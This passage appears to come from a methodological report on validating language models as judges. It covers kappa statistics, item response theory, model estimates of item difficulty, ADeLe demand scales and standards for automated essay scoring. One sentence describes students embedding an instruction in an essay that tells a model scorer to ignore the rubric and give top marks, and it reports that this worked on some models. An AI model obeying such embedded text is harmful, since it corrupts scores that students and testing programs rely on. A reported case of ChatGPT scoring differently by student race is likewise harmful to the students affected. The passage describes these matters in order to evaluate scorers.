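With only 64 replies per question, the figure of 0.34 is imprecise. Even if yes and no were equally common, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.57. Clinicians had helped write the questions, but the two people who answered them had no clinical training, so a trained clinician might answer some of them differently.

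Other results in medicine vary as well. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*. Where the studies reported agreement with experts, it was often moderate to strong but differed considerably between tasks. Reese and colleagues cite one project in which a panel of three models agreed with clinicians better than the clinicians agreed with each other. In another project they cite, models rated mental health responses on a ten-point scale and showed very little agreement with people. Reese and colleagues suspect that the scale and the broad criteria caused the low agreement, so they used yes-or-no questions about a single condition. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, goes further and gives its model grader a separate rubric for each prompt, which should leave less to interpret but requires someone to write every rubric.

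A low kappa on one question can mean that the model judges poorly or that the question is vague. Comparing it with the kappa between experts on the same question helps to show which. Suppose two experts agree 95 percent of the time on whether a proof's end result is right, but only 67 percent of the time on whether its logic is faulty. If yes and no are equally common on both questions, their kappas are 0.90 and 0.34. A model that had a kappa of 0.3 with one of these experts on faulty logic would be doing about as well as another expert. The same kappa on the end result would be far below the experts' 0.90, which would suggest that the model judges that question poorly.

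## Does a reliable demand level tell us how difficult a task is?

Coders can agree perfectly on the levels of a set of tasks even if the levels don't predict who will solve them. Suppose two coders agree on the level of each of eight tasks, two per TAG level, so kappa is 1. When a class tries the tasks, the success rates are 90 and 30 percent on the two memorization tasks, 80 and 40 percent on the procedures without connections, 70 and 50 percent on the procedures with connections, and 85 and 35 percent on the doing-mathematics tasks. The average is 60 percent at every level, so knowing a task's level doesn't help predict how many students will solve it. This doesn't affect kappa, because its formula doesn't include student responses.

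*A Modified Depth of Knowledge Framework for Word Problems* (Bostic, Folger and colleagues, 2023) adapted Webb's levels to word problems for grades 3 to 8. Three graduate students who had not helped develop the scheme trained for 90 minutes and practised on three problems together. They then coded six problems separately and agreed on four, for a reported kappa of 0.71. After a discussion, they coded seven more and agreed on five, for a reported kappa of 0.89. On each of the remaining two problems, one rater differed from the other two, so pairs of raters matched in 17 of 21 comparisons (81 percent). An ordinary kappa can't be higher than exact agreement, so the 0.89 may be a weighted kappa.

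Whatever the right figure is, the study had no student responses, so it doesn't show whether level 3 problems are harder than level 2. In one of the problems, Josephine collects $1,302 from ticket sales, including $630 from adults. Adult tickets cost $18 and child tickets cost $14, and students must find how many child tickets she sold. The answer is (1,302 − 630) ÷ 14, or 48, and the $18 is irrelevant. Some students will probably try to use it and get the wrong answer, which makes the problem harder, but the level descriptions don't mention unnecessary numbers.

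### Estimating difficulty from responses

The simplest measure of item difficulty is the proportion of students who answer correctly, but it depends on which students take the test. The same item looks easier in a strong class than in a weak one. Item response theory separates the two influences by giving each student an ability, $\theta$, and each item a difficulty, $b$, on one shared scale. In the one-parameter version, often called the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

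$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A student whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. Ability and difficulty are both measured in units called logits. The table shows the chances for two items, one 1.1 logits harder than the other.

| Student's ability | Item with difficulty 0 | Item with difficulty 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 11% |
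| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 48% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% |

If everyone in a class has an ability of 0, half of them will solve the first item. If everyone has an ability of 1, 73 percent will solve it, but its difficulty is still 0.

Researchers estimate difficulty from students' answers. If 25 percent of students with an ability of 0 solve an item, its difficulty is the natural logarithm of 0.75/0.25, or 1.1. Nobody knows the abilities beforehand, so software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. Students don't all need to answer the same items, which is useful for large surveys. According to *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models* (2025), the main international and US surveys of reading all depend on item response theory. Some tests use models with extra parameters for guessing and for how sharply an item separates strong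 students from weak ones.

### Harder thinking, harder items?

The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS) classifies its mathematics items as knowing, applying or reasoning. Like TAG levels, these categories are meant to describe the thinking an item requires. The thesis *Cognitive psychometric modelling of students’ mathematics performance* (Stiff, 2025) compared them with the measured difficulty of 85 fourth-grade items, using responses from just over 20,000 students in six English-speaking countries.

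Items in the top category, reasoning, were on average about 1.1 logits harder than knowing items, which would lower a student's chance of success from 50 to about 25 percent. Applying items were only 0.045 logits harder than knowing items, which would lower that student's chance by about one percentage point. When Stiff used more detailed topic categories, applying items were slightly easier than knowing items.

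The cognitive category and the broad topic together explained 27 percent of the variation in difficulty. More detailed versions of the official framework reached 34 percent. Stiff also coded the items on 19 attributes adapted from earlier research, such as whether an item involves proportions or needs a written answer. Two other coders checked 30 items and disagreed about only six of the 570 codes. These very reliable codes explained 42 percent of the variation, leaving more than half unexplained.

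Even 42 percent is probably too high, because 19 attributes can fit 85 items partly by chance. A standard correction for the number of attributes, which is only rough here, lowers the 27 percent to about 23 percent and the 42 percent to about 26 percent.

Some individual attributes are more informative than the totals. Items that needed a written answer were 0.67 logits harder than multiple-choice items, a much bigger difference than that between knowing and applying. A novel or non-routine context, which seems the attribute closest to "doing mathematics", made no detectable difference to difficulty once Stiff accounted for the other attributes.

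This doesn't mean the cognitive categories are wrong. Stiff notes that the organization behind TIMSS doesn't claim its framework explains every source of difficulty. The categories would need to predict difficulty closely only if someone relied on them to do so, for example by matching the number of items at each level to make two tests equally hard.

A demand level may still matter for what students learn. Stein and Lane (1996), in *Instructional Tasks and the Development of Student Capacity to Think and Reason*, related the tasks used in QUASAR classrooms to students' progress on a test of mathematical thinking. Students gained the most where tasks engaged them in doing mathematics or procedures with connections. They gained relatively little where teachers set up tasks procedurally, students carried them out that way, and the tasks required only one strategy and little explanation.

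This is evidence that the levels capture something important, which agreement statistics could not have provided. But sites that used demanding tasks may also have differed in other ways, such as having stronger teachers. The test consisted of high-level tasks, so it favored students who had practiced them. The result also concerns what happened in lessons, not just the tasks as printed.

### Asking a model how hard an item is

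Trying out new test items on students is slow and expensive, so researchers have asked language models to predict difficulty from the text. When the models simply rate an item's difficulty, their predictions are weak.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 models could rate the difficulty of 4,183 items from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The models saw the correct answers, and their ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with difficulty measured on real test takers. If both sets of values followed a bell curve, a model with that correlation would put two random items in the right order about 59 percent of the time, versus 50 percent for guessing. The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 averaged 0.34.

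Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, found similar results with ten models and 1,031 items from Brazil's national high school exam. Even with the most suitable of several prompts for each model, the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37.

| Study | Method | Correlation with student results |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Models rate difficulty | 0.04 to 0.44 (average 0.28) |
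| Brant and colleagues | Models rate difficulty | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| Acquaye and colleagues | Models estimate the percentage of students who will succeed | −0.14 to 0.15 |
| Acquaye and colleagues | Models play 300 students, and researchers count the right answers | 0.40 to 0.78 for selected models |
| Hoyl | A network learns from real students' responses | About 0.78 |

In both rating studies, the models tended to rate items as too easy. In the Brazilian study, OpenAI's o3 rated items about 3 points too low on a 10-point scale, GPT-4o 1.8 points too low, and most of the others about 1 point too low. The size of this error depends partly on how Brant and colleagues converted the exam's difficulty values to a 10-point scale, since a model's "4 out of 10" has no fixed meaning. Adding a constant to every rating would correct the average, but the items would still be poorly ordered by difficulty.

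A small average error can also be misleading. Llama 3 had the smallest typical error of the ten models, 1.40 points, mostly because it kept its ratings near the middle. Giving every item the average difficulty would have produced an even smaller error, 1.19 points, without distinguishing harder items from easier ones.

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, used models to predict the difficulty of 631 multiple-choice items from a US national mathematics test. Asking the models what percentage of students would answer correctly was almost useless. They did better when they answered each item 300 times in the role of students at four skill levels, and the researchers counted the right answers. The best single correlation with actual difficulty was 0.78, for twelfth-grade items. Combining three of Google's Gemma models raised it to 0.82, but the researchers chose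 those three because they had performed well on the same items. An average of all ten models gave 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the grade.

The simulated students didn't make the same mistakes as real ones. Their most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31 to 47 percent of items. With three wrong answers to choose from, chance alone would produce a match on about 33 percent. The simulation may therefore be useful for finding items that are too hard, but not for finding out what students misunderstand.

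Real student responses seem to be a better starting point for estimating difficulty. In *Synthetic Student Responses*, Hoyl (2026) used a language model to describe mathematics questions by features such as the number of solution steps, cognitive complexity and likely misconceptions. A separate neural network learned from over 250,000 student responses how those and other features relate to success. Its difficulty estimates for new questions correlated at about 0.78 with the measured values, enough to put about 78 percent of pairs of questions in the right order. Cognitive complexity is useful here as one of several clues, and the student responses determine its weight.

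### Does finding an item easy distort the estimate?

A model that solves nearly everything could easily underestimate how much students struggle. On the medical exam, more than 90 percent of the models solved 70 percent of the items in the third that people found hardest. The models' ratings were also worst on this exam, with an average correlation of 0.13.

But the models' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to whether they answered the items correctly. When a model got one item right and another wrong, it rated the one it got wrong as harder only about 56 percent of the time, on average across the models and exams. For GPT-5 the figure was 67 percent. Weaker models weren't better at rating difficulty for humans. Llama 2 7B, one of the least accurate at answering the items, had the lowest average correlation with human difficulty (0.04). The models may rate items as too easy because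 they are good at answering them, but these results don't establish that.

A model's own ability is a clearer obstacle when it has to play a student. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as weak students, the models' accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. Averaging GPT-5's ratings over several student roles raised its correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, but Li and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging out noise rather than to successful role-play.

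Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models weaker at mathematics often simulate students better. The Gemma models fit this pattern, but Qwen3 4B and Llama 3 8B do not. Qwen solved 93 percent of the items itself and had correlations of about 0.6, while Llama solved 81 percent and stayed below 0.45. The model family may matter as much as mathematical ability.

Li and colleagues also found that the models' ratings agreed more with each other than with student results, especially among the stronger models. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence of difficulty here too. The newest model in these rating and simulation studies is GPT-5, from 2025, so the exact correlations may not apply to current models.

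### Demand scales for AI benchmarks

Researchers also use demand levels to describe tests of AI systems. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It has 18 rubrics, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three example tasks per level. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, which reflects how long the task would take a fully competent person, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the task is to have appeared before in books, tests or online.

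GPT-4o applied all 18 rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the rubrics, five people rated a sample and then worked towards a consensus. Before the consensus, their agreement on the different scales ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 on an index that compares the spread of ratings with the spread that random ratings would have. GPT-4o's match with the consensus averaged 0.86. (The preprint calls this figure a rank correlation in one place and the agreement index in another.)

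The levels showed that some benchmarks don't test what their names suggest. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on several other abilities.

Zhou and colleagues looked beyond agreement, writing that people are not the gold standard for these levels and that a rubric also gains support if it predicts success. They gave 15 models the questions and defined a model's ability on each scale as the demand level at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because the task demands level 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

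For the main test, they trained a simple program to predict each model's successes and failures from the 18 levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The table shows how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.50. The other column is for a language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text.

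| Questions to predict | From demand levels | From the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on demand levels were no more accurate than those based on the text. They were more accurate than text-based predictions on unfamiliar material, where a prediction is most useful, but their accuracy was lower there than on familiar tasks. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

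Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version later published in *Nature*, reports about 88 percent accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed. In the preprint, 0.88 is GPT-4o's score on the measure in the table, and that measure is not the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have been 71 percent accurate.

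These results support the set of levels as a whole more than they support any single scale. Zhou and colleagues expect an important part of the predictions to come from volume, atypicality and guessability, which don't describe kinds of thinking.

### From students to AI systems

TAG levels assume a student with particular knowledge, so the same worksheet can be memorization for a fourth grader and a procedure for a kindergartner. ADeLe levels don't vary with the student, because they describe what a task requires from a solver that *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls "fully competent". For the same reason, an ADeLe level can't replace a TAG level.

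A TAG label also doesn't describe what a task requires of a language model. The T-shirt task with the set-up fee counts as "doing mathematics" because the student the experts had in mind has no well-rehearsed path to the answer. A model may have trained on thousands of problems with a fixed charge and a price per item, and perhaps on this exact task, in which case the path is well rehearsed for that model. ADeLe's atypicality scale is meant to account for such familiarity, but GPT-4o had to judge it without seeing the other models' training data.

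Measured difficulty doesn't carry over well between people and models either. Li and colleagues treated their 21 models as a class of students and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each item was for them. These estimates had a correlation with difficulty for people of 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT mathematics. Most of the mismatch came from items that were hard for people and easy for models. On each exam, most models failed at most 1.3 percent of the items in the easiest third for people.

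Difficulty for models is also harder to measure precisely. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers usually have tens or hundreds of models, far fewer than the students in a large testing program. About 5,000 students answered each of Stiff's TIMSS items, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 logits for an item that half of them solve. With 21 models, the standard error would be about 0.4 logits for such an item and about 1 logit for an item that 20 of the 21 solve, which is nearly as large as the gap between knowing and reasoning items. If all 21 solve an item, we can tell that it is easy for these models but not how easy.

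A current model would almost certainly solve all twelve of Fox and colleagues' middle school tasks. Its success rate would then be the same at all four TAG levels, so the labels would not indicate which tasks are difficult for it. The labels could still correctly describe what the tasks require of a seventh grader.

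## What do testing organizations require of a machine scorer?

Large testing programs train and monitor human scorers much as education researchers train coders, but they also have written rules for using machines to score. The first essay-scoring program, Project Essay Grade, dates from 1966 and predicted human scores from surface features such as word count. Later engines measure features more closely related to good writing. For example, e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), measures grammar, style and organization. It is trained on human-scored essays to combine these measurements into a prediction of the human score.

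### The 2012 guidelines

Large testing programs rely heavily on the limits in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). The framework addresses high-stakes tests on which a machine complements human scorers. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) lists these limits alongside other organizations' rules.

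A machine's scores should have both a quadratic weighted kappa and a correlation of at least 0.70 with human scores. At a correlation of 0.70, the machine's scores account for about half of the variation in the human scores (0.70 squared is 0.49). The machine's kappa should also be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters. If two people reach a kappa of 0.90 on an easy question, a machine with 0.72 fails this requirement even though it meets the 0.70 minimum.

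The other limits apply to the standardized mean difference, which is the machine's average score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. This difference should be no more than 0.15 in either direction across all test takers, and no more than 0.10 for any subgroup.

Of these checks, the mean difference targets systematic error. It would catch a machine that scores uniformly too low, such as the model in Sunkavalli's study that averaged 189 points below the human scores. The subgroup check can catch a machine that scores most students slightly too high and second-language writers too low, even if its overall average looks right.

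Neither check catches errors that cancel within a group, as Judge Q's do. The table compares Q with Judge P, which scatters its errors.

| Check | Limit | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa | At least 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Standardized mean difference | At most 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Human standard deviation divided by machine's | 0.67 to 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.27 |

(The last limit comes from a 2014 ETS report by Wang and von Davier.)

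Q passes every check in the table, and P narrowly fails one. Q would fail a subgroup check only if some group's tasks were concentrated at one end of the scale. In a textbook with half its tasks at level 3 and half at level 4, Q's average would be about half a standard deviation too low.

The testing company McGraw-Hill Education CTB found that its engines sometimes had a high weighted kappa but low exact agreement, because they kept giving scores one point away from the human score. Some programs therefore also require the machine's exact agreement with people to be no more than about 5 percentage points below the exact agreement between two people. Q would fail this check if two experts agreed on more than about 81 percent of the tasks.

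### Allowing for noisy human scores

A machine can also fail because the human scores are poor. A single rater's score includes that rater's random error, which no machine can predict. ETS researchers therefore proposed another measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, define it as

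$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

Here $M$ is the machine's score and $T$ is the "true score", the average score an answer would get from an unlimited number of comparable human raters. PRMSE is 1 for a perfect machine and 0 for one that gives every answer the overall average.

Nobody can observe the true score $T$, but researchers can estimate the variance of the raters' random error if two people score some of the answers. They subtract that variance from the average squared difference between the machine's scores and single human scores.

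Suppose human scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.6 reflects real differences between essays and 0.4 is rater error. Two raters would have a weighted kappa of 0.60. A machine whose average squared difference from a single rater is 0.5 could have a kappa of 0.67, which is higher than a second rater's but still below the 0.70 minimum. Because rater error accounts for 0.4 of that squared difference, only 0.1 is the machine's error, and PRMSE is 1 − 0.1/0.6, or 0.83.

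To find out how high PRMSE needs to be, Casabianca and colleagues distorted the machine's scores for one question from an English test for school students and recalculated the students' results. The table shows what happened on the shortest version of the test, where this question was worth about 9 percent of the points.

| Change to the machine's scores | Weighted kappa | PRMSE | Students at the same performance level as with human scores |
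|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 | 98.8% |
| Some random noise | 0.67 | 0.60 | 95.8% |
| More random noise | 0.57 | 0.46 | 90.0% |
| Scores raised by 0.57 standard deviations | 0.78 | 0.66 | 92.2% |

The raised scores pass the 0.70 limit for kappa and the first set of noisy scores fails it, even though the raised scores put more students at a different level. This result depends partly on where the boundaries between levels fall. Casabianca and colleagues suggest 0.70 as a possible minimum for PRMSE too, which all three distorted sets would fail. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, they would also consider the stakes and how much of the total score comes from the machine. These suggestions are tentative because the study distorted only one question.

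The mean-difference check is still needed alongside PRMSE, because a small constant gap between machine and true scores barely changes PRMSE. The gap, measured in standard deviations of the true score, lowers PRMSE by its square, so a gap of 0.57 lowers it by 0.32 and a gap of 0.15 lowers it by 0.02. If the expert labels are the true scores, Judge Q also has the higher PRMSE, at 0.81 compared with 0.36 for Judge P.

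The name "true score" is also a little misleading. If all the raters reward good spelling in a test of ideas, good spellers will have higher true scores even when their ideas are no better.

### Nearly ten million answers in Texas

In spring 2024, the Texas reading and writing tests for grades 3 to 10 produced about 9.7 million written answers to 16 short questions and eight essay questions. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a scoring engine made by the contractor Cambium supplied the final score for 71.8 percent of the answers, and people scored the rest. The engine learns from human scores and measures features of an answer's writing quality and meaning.

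Cambium first trained the engine on answers from earlier years. Soon after testing ended, it retrained the engine on that spring's answers, using 5,394 to 23,129 per short question and 2,515 to 8,144 per essay question. For each question, Cambium used 70 percent of these answers to train two models, 15 percent to combine the models, and 15 percent to check the result.

The engine scored every answer, but people also scored three kinds of answers without seeing the engine's score, and their score counted:

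- a random sample of about 10 percent
- answers with unusual features, such as many words missing from the training data
- answers on which the engine had low confidence

To measure confidence, Cambium trained another model to predict from the engine's outputs whether the engine's score would match the human score. People scored the answers in the lowest tenth by confidence. Because either version of the engine could flag an answer for human scoring, people scored about 16 percent of all answers.

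The table gives average results for the short questions.

| Answers | Exact agreement, two people | Exact agreement, engine and people | Kappa, two people | Kappa, engine and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Low confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% | 0.69 | 0.61 |

On the random sample, the engine matched the final human scores slightly more often than two people matched each other. This comparison favors the engine somewhat, because its training and checking data included more than a quarter of the sample. The engine's results were even better in a separate check on answers held out of training, but two people had agreed on the scores for most of those answers, so they were probably easier to score.

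The results for low-confidence answers show that the engine's confidence levels were informative. On one essay question, its grammar and spelling scores for these answers averaged 1.83 out of 4, while the human scores averaged 2.27. Students were not affected, because the human scores replaced the engine's. But this safeguard works only when the engine's outputs indicate low confidence. If the engine gives some kind of answer the wrong score with high confidence, the random sample can show how often this happens, but people will correct only the answers in that sample.

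On the random sample, weighted kappa for the essays ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, and every question met the 0.15 limit for the standardized mean difference. A two-point grade 3 question came closest to the limit, at 0.13, with the engine's scores averaging 0.91 points and the human scores 0.81.

Texas also set the limit for student groups at 0.15, while Williamson and colleagues recommend a stricter 0.10. The grade 3 question had a gap of 0.13 for all students, so the gaps for girls and boys could not both be below 0.10, and the question would have failed the stricter limit for at least one of the two groups. Even under the state's own rules, one two-point question fell short on exact agreement for boys, and one did for students still learning English.

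The agreement figures also leave out the roughly 10 percent of essays that automatic rules scored as zero without human review. Most of these received a zero because they had fewer than nine words or copied at least 80 percent of their text from the test.

### Extra evidence for generative models

A traditional scoring engine predicts human scores, so evidence that the human scores are sound also gives some support to the engine's scores. That support is missing when a language model is given only a rubric and an essay. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), in *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, therefore ask for more evidence for generative models than for traditional engines.

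Testing organizations want a testing program to justify its choice of model and document the prompt and examples it uses. They also want the program to have experts check whether the model's written reasoning fits the skill the test is meant to measure, and to report what is known about the model's training data and fairness.

A machine scorer's consistency needs its own study. In their trials, a fine-tuned Llama model gave the same scores every time, but GPT-4 did not, even with its randomness setting at zero. They recommend rescoring a fixed set of answers in each scoring period and reporting the variation as an additional source of error.

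Generative models also let students cheat in a new way, by writing an instruction in the essay that tells the model to ignore the rubric and award top marks. When Casabianca and colleagues tried this, it worked on some models but not on others.

They then compared GPT-4 with e-rater on essays from three tests, giving GPT-4 the question and the rubric but no scored examples.

| Test | Essays | GPT-4's kappa with people | e-rater's kappa with people |
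|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 569 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis (for teachers) | 357 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TOEFL (English as a foreign language) | 246 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

GPT-4 passed the 0.70 minimum on the GRE, but on both the GRE and Praxis, its median score was one point too high for essays that people scored 1, 2 or 3, and one point too low for those they scored 6. Judge Q's scores show a similar pattern.

The TOEFL results show how much GPT-4's agreement with human scores can depend on the human rater. Across all the essays, GPT-4's correlation with the human scores was 0.61. On the smaller set that two people had scored, its correlation with the second person was 0.79, higher than the 0.70 between the two people.

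### Results across many studies

GPT-4 is now an old model, and one trial can't show how language models score in general. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies from 2022 to August 2025. It gives no overall average because the studies used different statistics and often reported only a range or the best result. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many values were below 0.70. In one study, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and set of essays.

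Agreement tended to be higher with detailed rubrics, example essays and well-known public datasets, and lower with small sets of classroom essays. Li and colleagues describe these as loose patterns because few studies varied one condition at a time. Agreement may be higher on public datasets partly because the models saw those essays in training. About half the studies used GPT-4 and a third used GPT-3.5, so the review provides little evidence about current models. It found only three studies of elementary school students.

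*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results on machine scoring of short answers to ten questions from a public dataset of school students' work. Machine scores agreed less with human scores on reading questions than on science questions. GPT-style models, which generate text one word at a time, also agreed less with human scorers than models such as BERT, which process the whole answer at once.

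Hardy reports the second gap as 0.37 in the abstract, but the drop is that large only for a model starting from a kappa of zero. By Hardy's formula, a kappa of 0.78 would fall to about 0.58 for a GPT-style model, or to about 0.68 for a reading question. Hardy advises readers to trust only the direction of these effects. The gap between model types may also partly reflect how researchers used the models.

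How well people agreed on a question did not predict how well models scored it. There were only ten questions, so a moderate relationship could still exist. But a testing program shouldn't assume that a model will score a question well just because people score it consistently.

Hardy also suspects that the published results are too favorable. Nearly every other paper on this dataset left out weighted kappa or some of the ten questions.

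To illustrate possible unfairness, Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade essay twice, changing only the student's race in the prompt. ChatGPT gave the essay 1 point out of 2 when the student was "White" and 0 when the student was "Black". A single pair of scores could differ by chance, so the test needs to be repeated many times. But it could reveal a bias that the machine shares with human scorers, which the usual subgroup check can't.

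### Matching scores for the wrong reasons

Critics of machine scoring object that a machine can match human scores using features that have little to do with the skill being tested. Good writers often write more, so a program that only counted words could match human scores fairly well until students started padding their essays.

The first requirement is to inspect how the machine scores. Wood and colleagues say that the features a scoring engine measures should cover the skill being tested, and that a score should not be based on word count alone. Experts can compare a traditional engine's features and their weights with the rubric.

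A second reply is to compare the scores with other evidence about the same students. Machine scores should correlate with course grades, other parts of the test and writing from other occasions about as strongly as human scores do. Some colleges already have suitable records. *Automated Essay Scoring and the Search for Valid Writing Assessment* describes one, the New Jersey Institute of Technology, which has placement test scores, course grades and human-scored portfolios.

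Powers, Escoffery and Duchnowski propose having some people read essays carefully and others skim them. If the machine measures more than surface features, its scores should be closer to those of the careful readers. Programs can also send suspicious answers to people, as e-rater does with essays that are extremely long, repetitive or off topic.

These replies work better together than separately. Fluent writers tend to get good grades, so even a word count would probably correlate somewhat with grades. Inspecting a scorer's features helps rule out fluency as the only reason its scores correlate with grades, but such inspection is hardly possible with a language model that has billions of parameters. Software can highlight the words that most affected a score, though Casabianca and colleagues caution that such explanations aren't always useful and need checking themselves.

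A model that rates cognitive demand would have the same problem if it identified "doing mathematics" tasks by their length. Student learning could serve as the outside evidence, as it did for human codes in Stein and Lane's study. The model's codes for similar lessons should also be higher in classrooms where students gained more.

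## What evidence would justify using a model as a judge?

Whether a model is good enough depends on what people will do with its codes. Judge Q, which moves about half of the tasks at the outer levels one level toward the middle, would work well for screening out low-level tasks but badly for counting doing-mathematics tasks. A team should write down what decision it will use the codes for before it sees any results. Otherwise, it can easily pick a use that fits the model's results.

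### A validation study for the TAG

Suppose a team wants to know what share of 10,000 textbook tasks are doing mathematics, and plans to have a model code them all.

The team first fixes the model version, the prompt and the text that accompanies each task, such as the preceding pages of the book. Published rankings of judges won't help much in choosing the model, because a model's rank can change greatly between benchmarks. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 models on one benchmark and 20th on another. The team can try as many prompts as it likes, but only on tasks left out of the validation. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models could replace human coders on 20 datasets. With one standard way of prompting, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. Counting each model's best result from up to five ways of prompting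 raised this to 95. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the same items were used to pick the best prompt and to test it.

The next step is to draw a sample with enough tasks at every level. A random sample of 400 tasks from the routine textbook in earlier sections would contain only about 20 doing-mathematics tasks. To get more, one expert can quickly sort a larger pool into four piles, one for each level, and the team can draw from each. The team records the size of each pile so that it can weight the results to match the real mix of tasks. Sorting the pool by the model's codes would take less expert time, but if the team took its doing-mathematics tasks only from the model's pile, it would never find the ones the model misses.

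At least three experts then code every sampled task separately, without seeing the first sort or the model's codes. The team saves each expert's codes before the experts discuss their disagreements and settle on an expert label.

The results should include the full table of expert labels against model codes, with an interval for the accuracy at each level. The average signed error at each level (the model's level minus the experts') is also useful but easy to misread. For Judge Q, it is +0.48 for memorization, zero for the two middle levels and −0.48 for doing mathematics. Judge P, whose errors are scattered, has the same values at the two outer levels, because errors can only go up from the lowest level and down from the highest. Signed errors at the outer levels should therefore be compared with a baseline, such as each expert's signed error against the other experts. The full table distinguishes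 P from Q because all of Q's errors are one level away from the experts' label.

Zhu recommends breaking errors down further. In Zhu's experiment with science answers, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the model's 85 errors, so a team would know which lines to rewrite. Zhu also treated all answers to one question as a cluster when calculating intervals. Textbook tasks need similar treatment, because ten nearly identical fraction exercises provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

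### How many tasks per level?

Judge Q detects 52 percent of doing-mathematics tasks and never applies that label to anything else. If it labels 13 percent of a large collection as doing mathematics, the true share is 0.13/0.52, or 25 percent. But the team has to estimate the detection rate from its sample, and the table shows how the sample size affects this estimate of the share.

| Doing-mathematics tasks in the sample | 95% interval for the detection rate | True share implied by a report of 13% |
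|---|---|---|
| 25 | 34% to 70% | 19% to 39% |
| 50 | 39% to 65% | 20% to 34% |
| 100 | 42% to 62% | 21% to 31% |
| 200 | 45% to 59% | 22% to 29% |
| 400 | 47% to 57% | 23% to 28% |

Twenty-five tasks are enough to show that Q misses a lot, but too few to correct for what it misses. About 100 tasks per level seems a sensible minimum for estimating a share, and detecting a difference of a few percentage points requires several hundred.

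The table also assumes the team knows there are no false positives. If the model labels none of 100 tasks from other levels as doing mathematics, its false positive rate could still be about 3 percent. In the routine textbook, 95 percent of the tasks are at other levels, so a 3 percent rate would wrongly label 2.9 percent of the book as doing mathematics. Q gives that label to only 2.6 percent of the book, so every one of those labels could be wrong, and a check of 100 tasks might not reveal it. When a level is rare, the sample also needs several hundred tasks from the common levels.

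### Could the model replace one of the experts?

The table of errors doesn't show whether another person would have done better than the model. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose comparing the model with each human coder in turn. They recommend at least three coders and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

With three experts, the test first leaves out expert C and uses A and B as the standard. On each task, C or the model wins by matching more of the remaining experts, and they tie if they match equally many. For example, if A, B and the model chose level 4 and C chose level 3, the model wins that task.

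Suppose that over 100 tasks, C wins 12, the model wins 8 and the other 80 are ties. C is ahead by 0.04. Because a model is much cheaper than a person, Calderon and colleagues let it trail by a margin, $\varepsilon$, and test whether it trails by significantly less than that:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

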